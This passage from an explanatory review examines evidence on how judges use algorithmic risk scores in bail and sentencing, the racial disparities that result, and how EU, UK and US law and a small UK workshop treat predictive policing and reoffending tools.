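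In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than White defendants with identical scores, which widened the racial gap in bail. This happened mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. The 2025 version leaves this result out of its main text.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing for nonviolent felonies to divert low-risk defendants from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people on either side of the cutoff for diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended.

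The tool did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason is that judges were more lenient with young defendants, whom the tool scored as high-risk because of their age. The chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, and would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. According to the published version (2024), strict compliance would have lowered incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

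Some bail decisions in New York that looked like poor predictions may have been deliberate choices to spare young people.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The disparity grew in the courts that relied on the tool most, both because Black defendants had higher scores and because judges were more lenient toward White defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. An audit of the tool alone would have found only the difference in scores.

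### The law in Europe and the United Kingdom

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

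The Act bans only predictions of offending or reoffending based solely on profiling. Police may use tools that also draw on other information, but the Act classifies these as high-risk. High-risk tools are subject to duties such as impact assessment, transparency and human oversight, which take effect later than the ban. Forecasts about places are generally outside the ban because they do not assess individuals. Jorgensen and colleagues note that critics object to the exceptions for law enforcement, which they say permit many of the practices the Act appears to restrict.

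The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, and Jorgensen and colleagues describe its approach as mainly voluntary. Central government departments must publish details of the algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to. By 2025, police forces had published only two records of their algorithms.

General equality law does apply. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check its facial recognition software for racial and sex bias. A force that adopts a predictive model without checking it for bias could be challenged on the same ground.

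### The law in the United States

Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone who claims a violation of the US Constitution's equal protection guarantee has had to show discriminatory intent, not just unequal results. A challenge to a model that omits race but learns from biased arrests will therefore usually fail. Courts are much stricter when a government classifies people by race, so Huq's separate thresholds could be easier to challenge than the biased model they were meant to correct. Rodolfa and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether adjustments like theirs are lawful.

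Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programs that receive federal money, including many police departments and state courts. For decades, Justice Department regulations under Title VI prohibited practices with an unjustified disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one racial group, whatever the intent. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing under those regulations, which left enforcement to the government.

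In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions of its Title VI regulations. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but the repeal removed the most direct federal way to challenge a police or court model over its results alone.

State and local rules vary. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and documents behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local governments over disparate impact.

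### Which uses people accept

Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 people in the UK to judge 13 uses of AI in policing, with racial bias as the main concern. There were 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. They worked in mixed groups, so the ratings don't show whether police and community representatives disagreed.

Four of the six groups rated tools that predict reoffending, and all four called them an unacceptable risk. No other use received that rating from every group that rated it. The four groups objected to the idea itself and doubted that a score would prevent any crime. Groups disagreed about tools that predict who will become a victim, which three rated a medium risk and two an unacceptable one.

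All three groups that assessed maps of likely crime locations rated them medium risk, meaning that police could use the maps in specific contexts with rigorous checks. Participants worried about arrest data and feedback loops, and did not think more arrests were a worthwhile goal. They were more positive about using the maps to plan work with other public services.

The workshop was small, and the organizers recruited mostly through a police program on racial disparities, so the ratings do not measure public opinion. The information sheets also described known risks, including that reoffending scores could compound bias in arrests.

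Participants thought individual predictions would be better used to identify what would help a person not to reoffend. UK probation services already do some of this. Their assessment tools include questions about housing and benefits, and staff use the answers to plan supervision.
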